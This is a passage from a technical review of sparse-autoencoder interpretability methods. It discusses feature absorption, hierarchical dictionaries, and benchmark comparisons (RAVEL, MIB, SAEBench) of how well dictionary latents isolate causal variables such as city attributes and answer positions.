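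Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect with four artificial features, all of magnitude 1. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then allowed the second feature to occur only alongside the first, as Paris occurs only with France. The first feature's latent switched off whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's latent learned the sum of both directions. The first feature's latent developed this gap even though the first feature was present in 25% of samples and the second in 5%, which by the p·m² rule made the first five times as important to the reconstruction loss.

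Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption can leave reconstruction perfect. Suppose the child's latent includes a share δ of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent is weaker by δ whenever the child is present. The two changes cancel for any δ between 0 and 1, while the expected total strength is

P(both present) · (2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

This is lowest at δ = 1, when the parent's latent is completely off in the child's presence. (The proof lets the child's direction grow longer. With all directions held at length one, the total for a sample with both features falls from 2 to √2 instead of 1, so absorption still pays.)

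Absorption was only partial when the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 when the child was present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. An attribute latent may therefore stay partly active on cities that have their own latents.

Chanin and colleagues found evidence in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words. One latent in a public dictionary of about 16,000 seems to mean "starts with S", and it identifies such words fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But it doesn't activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word does. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a supervised probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent is about five times as strong on this word,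 so it supplies a similar amount of the letter's direction.

The language model also uses this information. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's spelling answer far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. To measure it, they take the words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these words on which the letter's own latents are all off and one other latent clearly supplies the letter. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536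 latents and an average of 40 active per token. The measure ignores partial absorption, so the true extent is probably greater.

Absorption may also explain why some edits fail. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by switching off the latent for the original letter and switching on the latent for another. The edits worked completely on some words and not at all on others, and they worked better with the 16,000-latent dictionaries than with the 65,000-latent ones. A letter latent that is inactive on certain words would produce this pattern, although other faults could too.

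Latents for names can also absorb attributes that, unlike first letters, are facts about the world. Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent activated on "she", "girl" and female names such as Lily. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work that used a second sparse autoencoder to break down the directions of the first. It split an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "German" and "Physicist", much as the Paris latent in the invented example contains France.

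### Latents for single tokens

If dictionaries tend to learn specific things, many of their latents should correspond to particular words. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined a public set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small. They estimated that 35–45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. In larger dictionaries, each latent responded strongly to fewer different tokens.

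These figures count entity latents imperfectly. Many common tokens, such as "the", do not name anything. A latent for French cities would also respond to "Paris" on its own, so a latent that responds to a token may not be specific to that token.

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the pattern to squared error and token frequency rather than to the sparsity term. Even in later layers, an activation closely resembles the one the model produces for the same token without any context. A small number of tokens make up much of the training text, so a dictionary can greatly reduce its error by memorising them. Consistent with this, the dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately for common tokens than for rare ones.

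One proposal is that the most common tokens get their own latents, while rarer tokens share latents with others of similar meaning. For example, Paris would have its own latent, and small French towns would share one. Changing a city's country without changing its other attributes should then work better for the small towns than for Paris. Sorting benchmark scores by how common each city's name is would test this.

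Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one fixed vector per token to the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, to free latents for other content. The new dictionaries matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to only one token. This supports the idea that token identity had been taking up latents. But the vector for "Paris" presumably also contains any information about France that the model derives from the name alone. The table could then supply the country just as a city latent does, so learning a separate latent for the country would do little to improve reconstruction.

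### General latents that dictionaries do learn

Some latents respond to properties that very different entities share. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for latents that distinguish entities Gemma 2 can recall facts about from those it cannot, using the activation on the last token of the name, as in the city edits. One latent is active on known basketball players, films, cities and songs, and another is active on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown.

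The second latent's direction also affects what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added it to the activations of the 2B chat model, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than before. It also refused a question about a famous player. The edit was strong, though, because the added vector was about twice as long as the activation.

Taken to its extreme, the argument from sparsity predicts that every famous entity's own latent would absorb the property of being known. This did not happen, perhaps partly because there are many more famous entities than latents, so most entities have to share latents. The known-entity latent is therefore good evidence against the idea that dictionaries learn only entities. It is weaker evidence about attributes like country. Paris and Tokyo are both known, so swapping this latent between them would change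 very little.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, study attributes closer to the ones that matter here. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, then looked for the single latent that best detected each of 93 continents and countries. Average detection was best in dictionaries with at least 65,536 latents, for both continents and countries. If larger dictionaries only replaced general latents with narrower ones, detection of continents should have become worse.

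Their largest dictionaries also contain general and specific latents that are active together. For example, a latent for John Coltrane comes under one for jazz, which comes under one for music. An entity latent can therefore exist without eliminating the latents for its attributes. However, these dictionaries encode vectors for whole texts, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested how well latents detect features, not the effects of editing them. A latent could detect France perfectly while the Paris latent still carried part of the country's direction. Their theory allows this because it guarantees only that a large enough dictionary will recover when each feature is active, not its exact direction, if one feature always accompanies another.

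### Dictionaries designed for hierarchies

Several newer designs try to keep both general and specific latents. In a Matryoshka dictionary, nested training encourages the first latents to stay general. In Bussmann and colleagues' comparison, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell only from 72% to 70%. The Matryoshka dictionary for the children's-story model had latents for Lily and Sue, and a latent for female names that stayed active on both.

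Bussmann and colleagues also tested whether removing the latents for one category leaves classifiers for other categories unaffected. Matryoshka dictionaries did considerably better than the alternatives. The test resembles the isolation score, but it measures classifiers trained on the activations instead of the language model's own answers.

Other designs build in the hierarchy more explicitly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each general latent a small dictionary for narrower concepts, such as breeds under "dog". *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows a specific latent to be active only when its parent is, which prevents the kind of absorption in which the parent switches off completely. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAE dictionaries had about as little absorption as Matryoshka ones and contained more parent–child pairs that passed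 a test of related meaning.

That test was needed because two latents being active together is weak evidence of a hierarchy. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" whose supposed parent was a latent about time. The time latent met the usual criterion for a parent because it was slightly active on the political words.

A tree also suits some attributes better than others. Paris can come under France, and France under Europe, but Paris's language does not fit in that chain, because people also speak French in Montreal. Each latent in Cao and colleagues' design has only one parent, so a Paris latent under a France latent cannot also come under a latent for French-speaking places, and it may still absorb the language. Cao and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries with probes and patterns of activity, so their results do not show whether an edit could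 change Paris's country without changing its language.

### Which part of the loss is responsible

The third link in the argument is that dictionaries trained on squared error lack clean latents for attributes. There is a convincing mechanism for why they would learn entities instead, and direct evidence from real models that specific latents absorb first letters and, in at least one case, gender. The evidence for countries and continents is weaker, because the embedding dictionaries do contain latents that detect them, and it is unknown how cleanly those latents could be used to change a city's country or continent. The claim that attribute latents can have gaps is therefore well supported, but the claim that dictionaries fail to learn attributes at all is too strong.

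The sparsity term seems to cause most of the absorption, and a further result from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg comes close to isolating its effect. In their dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best shared latent covered only 24–39% of the words in three of those groups, which had acquired latents of their own. With 131,072 latents, coverage rose back above 93%. But the largest dictionary also allowed 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 for the other two. When they allowed 128 at the smaller sizes too, the dip in coverage disappeared, although the error term had not changed.

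The Matryoshka results also support this. Those dictionaries still minimise squared error, but they reduce absorption by minimising it for small groups of latents as well as for the full set. In a small group, minimising squared error favours general latents, as it did in the invented example with only eight latents.

Squared error still contributes in two ways. It rewards a dictionary for representing the identities of common tokens, which account for a large part of the activation. It also rewards a TopK dictionary for merging a country into a city latent, because the number of active latents is limited and the merge lets another latent reduce the error further. Neither effect depends on the country having low variance, so replacing squared error with a measure of the model's output, while keeping the same limit on active latents, might leave many of the entity latents in place.

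## How far do sparse autoencoders trail on benchmarks with known causal variables?

If a dictionary stores a city's country inside a latent for that city, swapping latents should change either most of the city's attributes or almost none. The first benchmark results look much like this, but a poor choice of latents could also have produced them.

### RAVEL's first scores

RAVEL covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes, such as a laureate's field or an object's colour, for a total of 23. Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompt templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, so that an edit would rarely fail just because the model didn't know the fact. The model answered 94–97% of the remaining prompts correctly.

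They tested every method in two ways. One test used entities that were absent from the method's training data, and the other used familiar entities in new prompt templates. These are the disentanglement scores, averaged over the five types:

| Method | Supervision | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Labels, for selection only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
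| Sparse autoencoder | Labels, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked neurons | Counterfactual answers | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masked neurons, multi-task | Counterfactual answers | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Counterfactual answers | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | Counterfactual answers | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA uses the activations' principal components as its features. The probe learns a subspace from attribute labels, without any interventions.

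The sparse autoencoder trails multi-task DAS by 11.5 points on unseen entities and by 18.8 on unseen contexts. These gaps understate the difference, because an edit that changes nothing would score a little under 50, falling short of 50 only because the model makes a few mistakes. On average, the sparse autoencoder's edits were about as good as no edit, and masked neurons were only slightly better.

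The average also includes attributes that defeat every method. Each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense, for example, so a method can't learn the values for new verbs from the old ones. On unseen verbs, multi-task DAS scored 49.5 and the sparse autoencoder 48.1. On unseen cities the scores were 73.4 and 52.8, and the cause and isolation scores show where the difference came from:

| City attribute | SAE cause | SAE isolation | Multi-task DAS cause | Multi-task DAS isolation |
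|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15 | 83 | 69 | 92 |
| Country | 70 | 40 | 66 | 83 |
| Language | 5 | 92 | 52 | 86 |
| Latitude | 17 | 92 | 48 | 91 |
| Longitude | 21 | 93 | 46 | 93 |
| Time zone | 14 | 91 | 62 | 93 |

For five of the six attributes, the sparse autoencoder's edit rarely changed any attribute, even the one it targeted. For country, it succeeded slightly more often than multi-task DAS, but it also disturbed the other attributes about 60% of the time. Latents that represent whole cities would produce both failures.

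A bad way of choosing latents could also lower the scores of sparse autoencoders. Huang and colleagues chose latents with linear classifiers, and their results for the adversarial probe suggest that this lowered the scores considerably. At layer 7, a linear classifier could read off the continent of an unseen city with 96% accuracy. But swapping the continent subspace that the probe had learned changed the model's answer only 21% of the time, compared with 86% for plain DAS. The probe did not have to use a dictionary's directions, so a bad dictionary cannot explain its low score. The probe's best subspaces were also small, usually 32 or 128 dimensions for attributes that are easy to read off, whereas DAS usually did better with 512 or 2,048. Apparently, changing the answer takes more directions than reading the continent does.

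The dictionaries were weak by later standards. Each had 16,384 latents, and Huang and colleagues trained it on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, or about six activations per latent. Their edit formula also doesn't correct for reconstruction error, so a poor reconstruction could have lowered the scores even when the edit swapped the right latents.

The two tests allow a rough check of the idea that common entities get their own latents while other entities share them. The dictionaries were trained only on entities from the training set, so an unseen city could not have had its own latent. If sharing makes attributes easier to separate, the sparse autoencoder should do better on unseen cities than on familiar ones. It scored 52.8 on unseen cities and 50.4 on familiar ones, but DAS, multi-task DAS and PCA all showed a difference of about the same size or larger. The difference therefore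 probably comes from the tests and not from the latents.

Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores of PCA and sparse autoencoders to missing supervision, and their ranking of the methods broadly fits this explanation. But they did not use counterfactual supervision even to choose the sparse autoencoder's latents.

### The same masks for every kind of feature

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues removed the difference in how features are selected by training the same kind of mask over neurons, principal components and SAE latents, using the same counterfactual answers. Only DAS still learns the features themselves from the task. For the SAEs, they used Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B and Llama Scope on Llama-3.1-8B, public dictionaries trained on far more text than RAVEL's.

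MIB keeps three of RAVEL's city attributes and adds very different variables. In its multiple-choice task (MCQA), a prompt might state that a box is brown, ask what colour the box is, and list four colours labelled A to D, with brown at D. The proposed causal model first computes the position of the right option, here fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. To test for the position variable, the researcher takes a second prompt with different letters as labels and the right option in another place, say second. An edit that copies only the position from the second prompt into the original should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original prompt. If the model gives a letter from the second prompt instead, the edit has transferred the answer letter. ARC, a set of school science questions, has the same format and variable.

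In the addition task, the variable is the carry from the ones column. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so replacing only the carry in the first sum with that of the second should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The score is the share of edits after which the language model gives the answer that the causal model predicts. For cities, half the prompts ask about the target attribute and half about another, so changing nothing again scores 50. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best. These are the scores at the best layer, with Gemma first and Llama second:

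| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85 / 83 | 71 / 80 | 70 / 74 | 72 / 72 | 62 / 62 |
| Country | 67 / 64 | 65 / 59 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 | 57 / 53 |
| Language | 70 / 70 | 58 / 64 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 | 56 / 57 |
| Answer position, MCQA | 93 / 91 | 84 / 73 | 81 / 74 | 65 / 65 | 77 / 68 |
| Answer position, ARC | 88 / 84 | 80 / 82 | 81 / 83 | 70 / 67 | 74 / 72 |
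| Carry | 35 / 65 | 43 / 58 | 44 / 56 | 44 / 55 | 35 / 45 |

The best layer shows what a method can do when the researcher knows where to look, though picking the highest of many scores inflates all of them somewhat. The averages over all layers are lower:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 63 / 62 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
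| Country | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 47 / 48 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Language | 62 / 63 | 54 / 58 | 50 / 53 | 53 / 55 | 45 / 47 |
| Answer position, MCQA | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 52 / 53 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
| Answer position, ARC | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 64 / 72 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
| Carry | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 37 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |

MIB has no SAE scores for a third model, Qwen-2.5, or for indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

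### City attributes

At the best layer, sparse autoencoders trail DAS by 7 to 13 points on city attributes. They come closer to neurons in Gemma, matching them for continent and language but trailing by 9 points for country. In Llama, they trail neurons for all three. Averaged over layers, they trail neurons by 1 to 4 points and lead PCA by 1 to 3 points for every attribute in both models. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless write that, apart from the whole activation, SAE features did worst "across the board".

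On the benchmark's web page, Mueller and colleagues list the continent variable in Gemma as the only one for which sparse autoencoders provide better features than neurons. The scores are 72 and 71. The test set has 1,000 examples, according to Arad and colleagues, so chance would shift a score like this by about 1.5 points. Sparse autoencoders trail neurons by two points when the scores are averaged across layers.

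Comparing the sparse autoencoder with swapping the whole activation is more informative, because a method has to clearly beat that swap to show that it has isolated an attribute. The sparse autoencoder does so for continent, scoring 72 against 62 in both models. For country and language it leads by at most 4 points, and for country in Gemma it trails by one. A mask over neurons scored 65 there, so country is at least partly separable from the other attributes in Gemma's activations, but a mask over the dictionary's latents could not separate it. This is the best evidence in MIB that a dictionary trained on squared error lacks clean latents for an attribute.

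Sparse autoencoders' higher score on continent than on country also fits the p·m² loss from omitting a feature, since more cities share a continent than a country. But DAS and masked neurons also score higher on continent, so continent may simply be easier to separate.

### Answer position

The gap is much wider for the answer position. On MCQA, the sparse autoencoder's best layer scores 65 in both models, compared with 84 and 73 for neurons and 93 and 91 for DAS. Each MCQA test set has only 50 questions, so these scores could easily be off by several points. On ARC, where the corresponding test set has 1,188 questions, the sparse autoencoder trails neurons by 10 points in Gemma and 15 in Llama.

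At the best layer, the sparse autoencoder also does worse than swapping the whole activation, in both tasks and both models. This is odd, because a mask is free to swap every latent. But MIB's edits keep the original activation's reconstruction error. With e(x) for the error x − x̂, swapping every latent gives

p′ = x̂(t) + e(p) = t − (e(t) − e(p))

The result is the whole activation t, except that the reconstruction error still comes from the original prompt. If the errors contained nothing relevant to the task, the mask could therefore match the whole-activation score. When it scores lower, either the errors contain something relevant or training failed to find a good mask.

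The masks over latents may have been poorly trained, since there are far more latents than neurons to choose from. For the country in Gemma, even the PCA mask scored 4 points less than swapping everything, although it could have selected everything. Three of the four shortfalls for the answer position are at most 5 points, so poor training could explain them too. The fourth, on MCQA in Gemma, is 12 points but comes from the small test set.

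MIB's other multiple-choice variable, the answer letter, provides a cleaner test. The model computes its output from the final token's last-layer activation alone, so swapping that whole activation is certain to transfer the answer, without separating the letter from other variables. On ARC in Gemma, masked neurons reached 99 at their best layer and PCA reached 98, but the sparse autoencoder reached 89. In Llama, it reached 94 and the other two reached 100. Most likely, the reconstruction error left in place sometimes contained enough of the old answer to preserve it. An autoencoder trained to minimize squared error can therefore leave out content that determines the model's output, although these scores don't show whether that content had low variance.

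For DAS, Mueller and colleagues used an eighth of the activation's dimensions for city attributes but only 16 for the answer position. A random 16-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations would hold about 0.7% of their variance. The sparse autoencoder trails DAS most where DAS uses the fewest dimensions, as one would expect if dictionaries neglect variables with little variance. However, the 16 dimensions were not random, and the PCA results suggest that they may have held much more than 0.7% of the variance.

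### The carry

We can learn little about sparse autoencoders from the carry scores because no method clearly found the carry. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance-level. DAS reached 65 in Llama, but probably not by finding the carry. In half of the test pairs, the sums differed in whether there was a carry but were otherwise designed to minimize unintended changes. In these pairs, the carry determines the tens digit of the answer, so an edit that transferred the tens digit would look as if it had transferred the carry. With randomly chosen pairs, where this shortcut doesn't work, the edits failed completely. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that none of the methods can reach.

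### PCA as a check on the variance argument

PCA orders its directions by variance, but a complete set of components loses no information, and the mask can select a component with very little variance as easily as the largest one. Masked PCA should therefore do better than sparse autoencoders if they do badly because they discard low-variance content, but it should do badly too if the problem is that directions based on variance don't match causal variables.

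The comparison depends on which activations the components came from. Mueller and colleagues seem to have computed them from the task's own prompts, since they blame PCA's poor MCQA scores on having only about 100 examples, though MIB's appendix does not say so directly. They deliberately varied the answer position a great deal in those prompts, but it may account for much less of the variance in the ordinary text that dictionaries are trained on. A few hundred activations yield at most a few hundred components, so PCA does lose information on MCQA. For ARC and the city attributes, they had thousands of examples, enough for a complete or nearly complete set of components.

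On ARC, PCA does as well as neurons for the answer position, scoring 81 in Gemma and 83 in Llama. Directions based on variance are therefore usable for this variable, at least when the variance comes from the task. The sparse autoencoder scores 11 points below PCA in Gemma and 16 below in Llama. Lost information may explain part of this gap, but so may training the autoencoder on other text, or the way it divides activations into sparse latents.

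The MCQA results are harder to reconcile with the variance argument. PCA scored 81 and 74 at its best layer, well above the sparse autoencoder's 65, even though it used an incomplete set of components and its edits could change only those few hundred directions. At that layer, much of the information about the answer position must therefore have been in the directions of greatest variance for these prompts.

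The result differs again for cities, where PCA's best-layer scores are within 3 points of the sparse autoencoder's for every attribute in both models, and usually lower. Lost information can hardly explain PCA's low scores, and the sparse autoencoder, which does lose information, scores about the same. Discarded low-variance content is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the autoencoder's low scores on city attributes. Individual neurons score higher than both on most attributes, even though nobody selected them for any purpose, and it is unclear why.

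The original RAVEL experiments give less clear evidence for the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues used classifiers to choose the principal components that encode an attribute, the classifiers mostly picked the leading ones. Swapping these components changed the other attributes too, and on unseen cities PCA had a cause score of 42 and an isolation score of 35. This suggests that the attributes were in high-variance directions but were not separated from each other. However, the classifiers' penalty on large weights could partly explain why they picked the leading components, because a component with large values needs only a small weight.

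### SAEBench's version of the test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures, including a version of RAVEL. For this version, they trained masks for both cause and isolation, as in Huang and colleagues' multi-task methods. A typical score is about 0.70. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, obtained 0.706 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents and 0.696 for one with about 16,000.

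The scores of 48.6 in the original RAVEL and 70 in SAEBench aren't directly comparable. SAEBench uses Gemma-2-2B instead of Llama2-7B, and it covers only six attributes of cities and Nobel laureates. One of these is a laureate's gender, which even the original sparse autoencoder changed 64% of the time, and none is as hard as a verb's past tense. Karvonen and colleagues also kept only the 500 entities on which the model was most accurate, and their masks had supervision that the original selection of latents lacked.

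A comparison within SAEBench is safer. Karvonen and colleagues trained a multi-task DAS subspace and a mask together as an upper reference, which scored 0.87. If an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, the Gemma Scope dictionaries cover a little over half of the distance to that reference. The result is similar for cities in MIB, where the sparse autoencoder's best-layer scores, averaged over the three attributes, are about halfway between 50 and the DAS score in both models. These figures are rough, and the SAEBench reference had ten passes through the training data while the dictionaries' masks had two. Still, sparse autoencoders did much better in these comparisons than in the original RAVEL result, where they did no better than leaving the model unchanged.

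Unlike MIB, SAEBench also leaves the reconstruction error out of the edited activation. Karvonen and colleagues chose this because adding the error back lowered the cause score and often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. One likely reason is that the error from the Paris activation still contains information about Paris, which makes the model more likely to give its original answer. If so, the dictionary misses some information relevant to these attributes. But 0.02 is small compared with the gap of about 0.17 between the dictionaries and the reference. The missing information may matter somewhat more than this, because leaving out the error can also damage the model's other answers, which would offset some of the improvement.

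### Does better reconstruction help?

Karvonen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a dictionary's reconstruction error and how well it separates attributes, although we might expect one if squared error were the main obstacle. They ranked the designs by how well each preserves the language model's predictions at a given number of active latents, and this ranking did not reliably match the rankings on other measures. Matryoshka dictionaries scored best on RAVEL in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, although TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries preserved the predictions better.

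That result also matters for proposals to train dictionaries on the model's output. Karvonen and colleagues measured fidelity by both squared error and the language model's prediction loss after the reconstruction replaced the activation. A dictionary can thus preserve the output well on ordinary text and still be worse at separating a city's attributes. In an extreme example they give, a dictionary with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

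Sparsity had a more consistent effect. RAVEL scores were highest with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the range researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tight limit forces a dictionary to merge several concepts into each latent, the same mechanism that makes a city latent absorb its country. However, more active latents also improve reconstruction. SAEBench writes the reconstruction into the model without correcting its errors, so part of the improvement could come from disrupting the model less.

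### How reliable are these benchmarks?

Chanin tested six of SAEBench's measures for noise and for whether they can distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. RAVEL did better than most of the others. Across five runs on the same dictionary with different random seeds, its disentanglement score had a standard deviation of 0.001, so two dictionaries tested once each need to differ by only about 0.004 for the difference to be reliable.

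The cause and isolation scores were much noisier than their average, with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 compared with 0.001. If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, so they must move almost exactly in opposite directions. The mask apparently swaps slightly more in some runs than in others, which increases success on the target but also does more damage elsewhere. The average is therefore a much better basis for comparing dictionaries than either score alone. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka designs with three training runs each, a different design had the highest cause score in every run.

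Chanin also tested two broken dictionaries, one with its latents' directions shuffled and one with random weights. Both scored 0.29, compared with 0.70 for the intact dictionary. The test can therefore detect a useless dictionary, but the size of the drop is misleading. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, so the broken dictionaries must also have damaged the model's ordinary answers, presumably because SAEBench replaces the activation with their reconstruction. This version of RAVEL thus measures reconstruction quality as well as how well a dictionary separates attributes.

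A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some of the other measures for this problem using artificial data with known features, but he could not check RAVEL this way because it requires a real language model that answers questions about real entities.

Two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed his tests outright. The first is the kind of test Bussmann and colleagues used to check whether Matryoshka dictionaries keep categories separate. The second uses latents to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. In versions that removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if untrained dictionaries were better. On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary also scored below 11 of 35 trained ones for spurious correlation removal.

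This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries. It also affects the finding that better reconstruction doesn't improve other scores, since a faulty measure would not track reconstruction quality even if the property it was meant to measure did. The RAVEL comparison is less affected by this problem, and Matryoshka dictionaries lead there too.

Mueller and colleagues include no comparable estimate of noise for MIB in their tables. Differences of one or two points between neurons, PCA and sparse autoencoders on city attributes are best treated as ties. The gaps of 10 points or more, both on ARC and between DAS and sparse autoencoders on the continent attribute, are too large to be sampling error.

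### Newer results on MIB

In the shared task that Arad and colleagues organised in 2025, only one team entered MIB's causal-variable track, and it submitted two methods. The improvements came from low-dimensional and non-linear projections of activations. They raised the top average score for the continent variable in Llama, while the sparse autoencoder's score stayed the same, so the gap on that variable grew.

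The regional method of Shafran and colleagues, which also learns its features without supervision, is more useful for explaining the gap. They trained it on 100 million activations from ordinary text, with up to 32,000 regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and ten directions of local variation, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. The method describes an activation as

x ≈ Σₖ Rₖ(x) (μₖ + Wₖzₖ)

where Rₖ(x) is the probability that the activation belongs to region k, and zₖ gives its position within the region. A mask can then swap an activation's region, its position within the region, or both. On MIB's city and MCQA tasks, the method beat masked neurons in five of eight comparisons.

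The regional method's description of an activation is also approximate, so an unsupervised method can lose some information and still do well. It scores close to DAS with supervision only in the mask, which also counts against Huang and colleagues' explanation that the low scores come from missing supervision. But the regional method differs from a sparse autoencoder in its loss, its lack of a sparsity penalty and its use of subspaces instead of single directions, and MIB's scores cannot show which of these differences matters.

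## What happens inside a circuit that is already understood?

MIB's scores show how far sparse autoencoders trail, but not which variables a dictionary handled badly or why. Researchers can find that out more easily in a circuit, a group of model components that performs a task, when they already know which components belong to it and what information passes between them. One of the most closely studied circuits lets GPT-2 small complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

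### Three variables in one sentence

This task is indirect object identification. Three facts describe each prompt: which name is repeated (John), which name appears only once and is therefore the answer (Mary), and which of the two comes first.

The circuit consists mainly of attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. A head computes a query vector at the current token, compares it with a key vector at each earlier token, and copies mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. In this circuit, early heads detect that "John" appears twice and record the name and its position. Other heads carry this information to the last token, where it steers the final group, the name mover heads, away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

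In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested dictionaries at many points in this circuit and concluded that sparse autoencoders performed worse than supervised dictionaries. In a revised version with the same title (2025), they added newer kinds of sparse autoencoder and reached a more favourable conclusion.

### A dictionary made from labels

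The supervised dictionary needs no gradient descent. For each possible answer name, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations on prompts with that answer, then subtracted the average over all prompts:

u(answer = Mary) = E[x | answer = Mary] − E[x]

They did the same for each repeated name and for the two possible orders. The reconstruction of an activation is then the overall average plus three vectors:

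x̂ = E[x] + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

To change the answer name from Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's. They compared the result with a more direct edit, which replaces the activation with the one the model really computes when the prompt contains Anna instead of Mary. In the first version, the two edits led to the same next token more than 80% of the time. (The score says little about edits to the repeated name, because leaving the activation alone often gave the same token too.)

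These vectors come from labels alone, without training on counterfactual answers. In RAVEL, probes trained on labels were bad at editing attributes, so the success here may depend on the prompts. The three facts vary independently, so averaging over all prompts whose answer is Mary cancels out the repeated name and the order. Averaging over all European cities would not cancel out their languages in the same way. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares when attributes are correlated.

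The choice of variables also mattered. Describing each prompt by its first, second and third names instead produced reconstructions that no longer preserved the model's behaviour well. Researchers therefore need to know something about the circuit before they can build a good supervised dictionary for it.

### Reconstruction, control and interpretability

Makelov and colleagues trained some sparse autoencoders only on task prompts and others on ordinary web text, then compared both kinds with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

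The test of a reconstruction uses the gap between the log-probabilities of the answer name and the repeated name, which averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model. A reconstruction is sufficient if replacing the activation with it preserves this gap. It is necessary if removing it from the activation, while keeping the reconstruction error, damages the gap as much as replacing the activation with its average.

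To test control, they allowed a fixed number of latents to change. A greedy search removed latents active on the original prompt and added latents active on the target prompt, choosing those that brought the activation closest to the target activation in squared distance. The search could pick different latents for every prompt, which is more lenient than a learned mask that must work on all prompts. But because the search used squared distance, it could miss a small change to the activation that would have had a large effect on the answer.

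To measure interpretability, they checked whether a latent was active on the prompts that fit a simple description, such as "the answer is Mary". They scored the match with F1, which is high only if the latent is active on most of those prompts and few others.

Sparse autoencoder latents were reasonably interpretable, and many scored above 0.8 whether the autoencoders were trained on task prompts or web text. One web-text latent responded only to the name Ashley, and another responded to 23 names, including Elijah, Eric and Emily. On ordinary text, a latent like the second one was active before words starting with "E".

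For reconstruction, the task-trained dictionaries did much better than the web-text ones. The control results varied the most:

| Dictionary | Training data | Latents changed | How well edits worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled task prompts | 2 | Over 80% agreement with the direct edit |
| Gated or TopK | Task prompts | 2 | Close to supervised |
| Standard | Task prompts | 2 to 6 | Worked for order, only slightly for the answer name |
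| Standard, random fixed directions | Task prompts | 2 to 6 | Much worse |
| Standard | Web text | Often 32 or more | Poor, with some failures even at 32 |

Gated sparse autoencoders determine whether a latent is active separately from estimating its strength. Standard sparse autoencoders penalize the sum of the latents' strengths.

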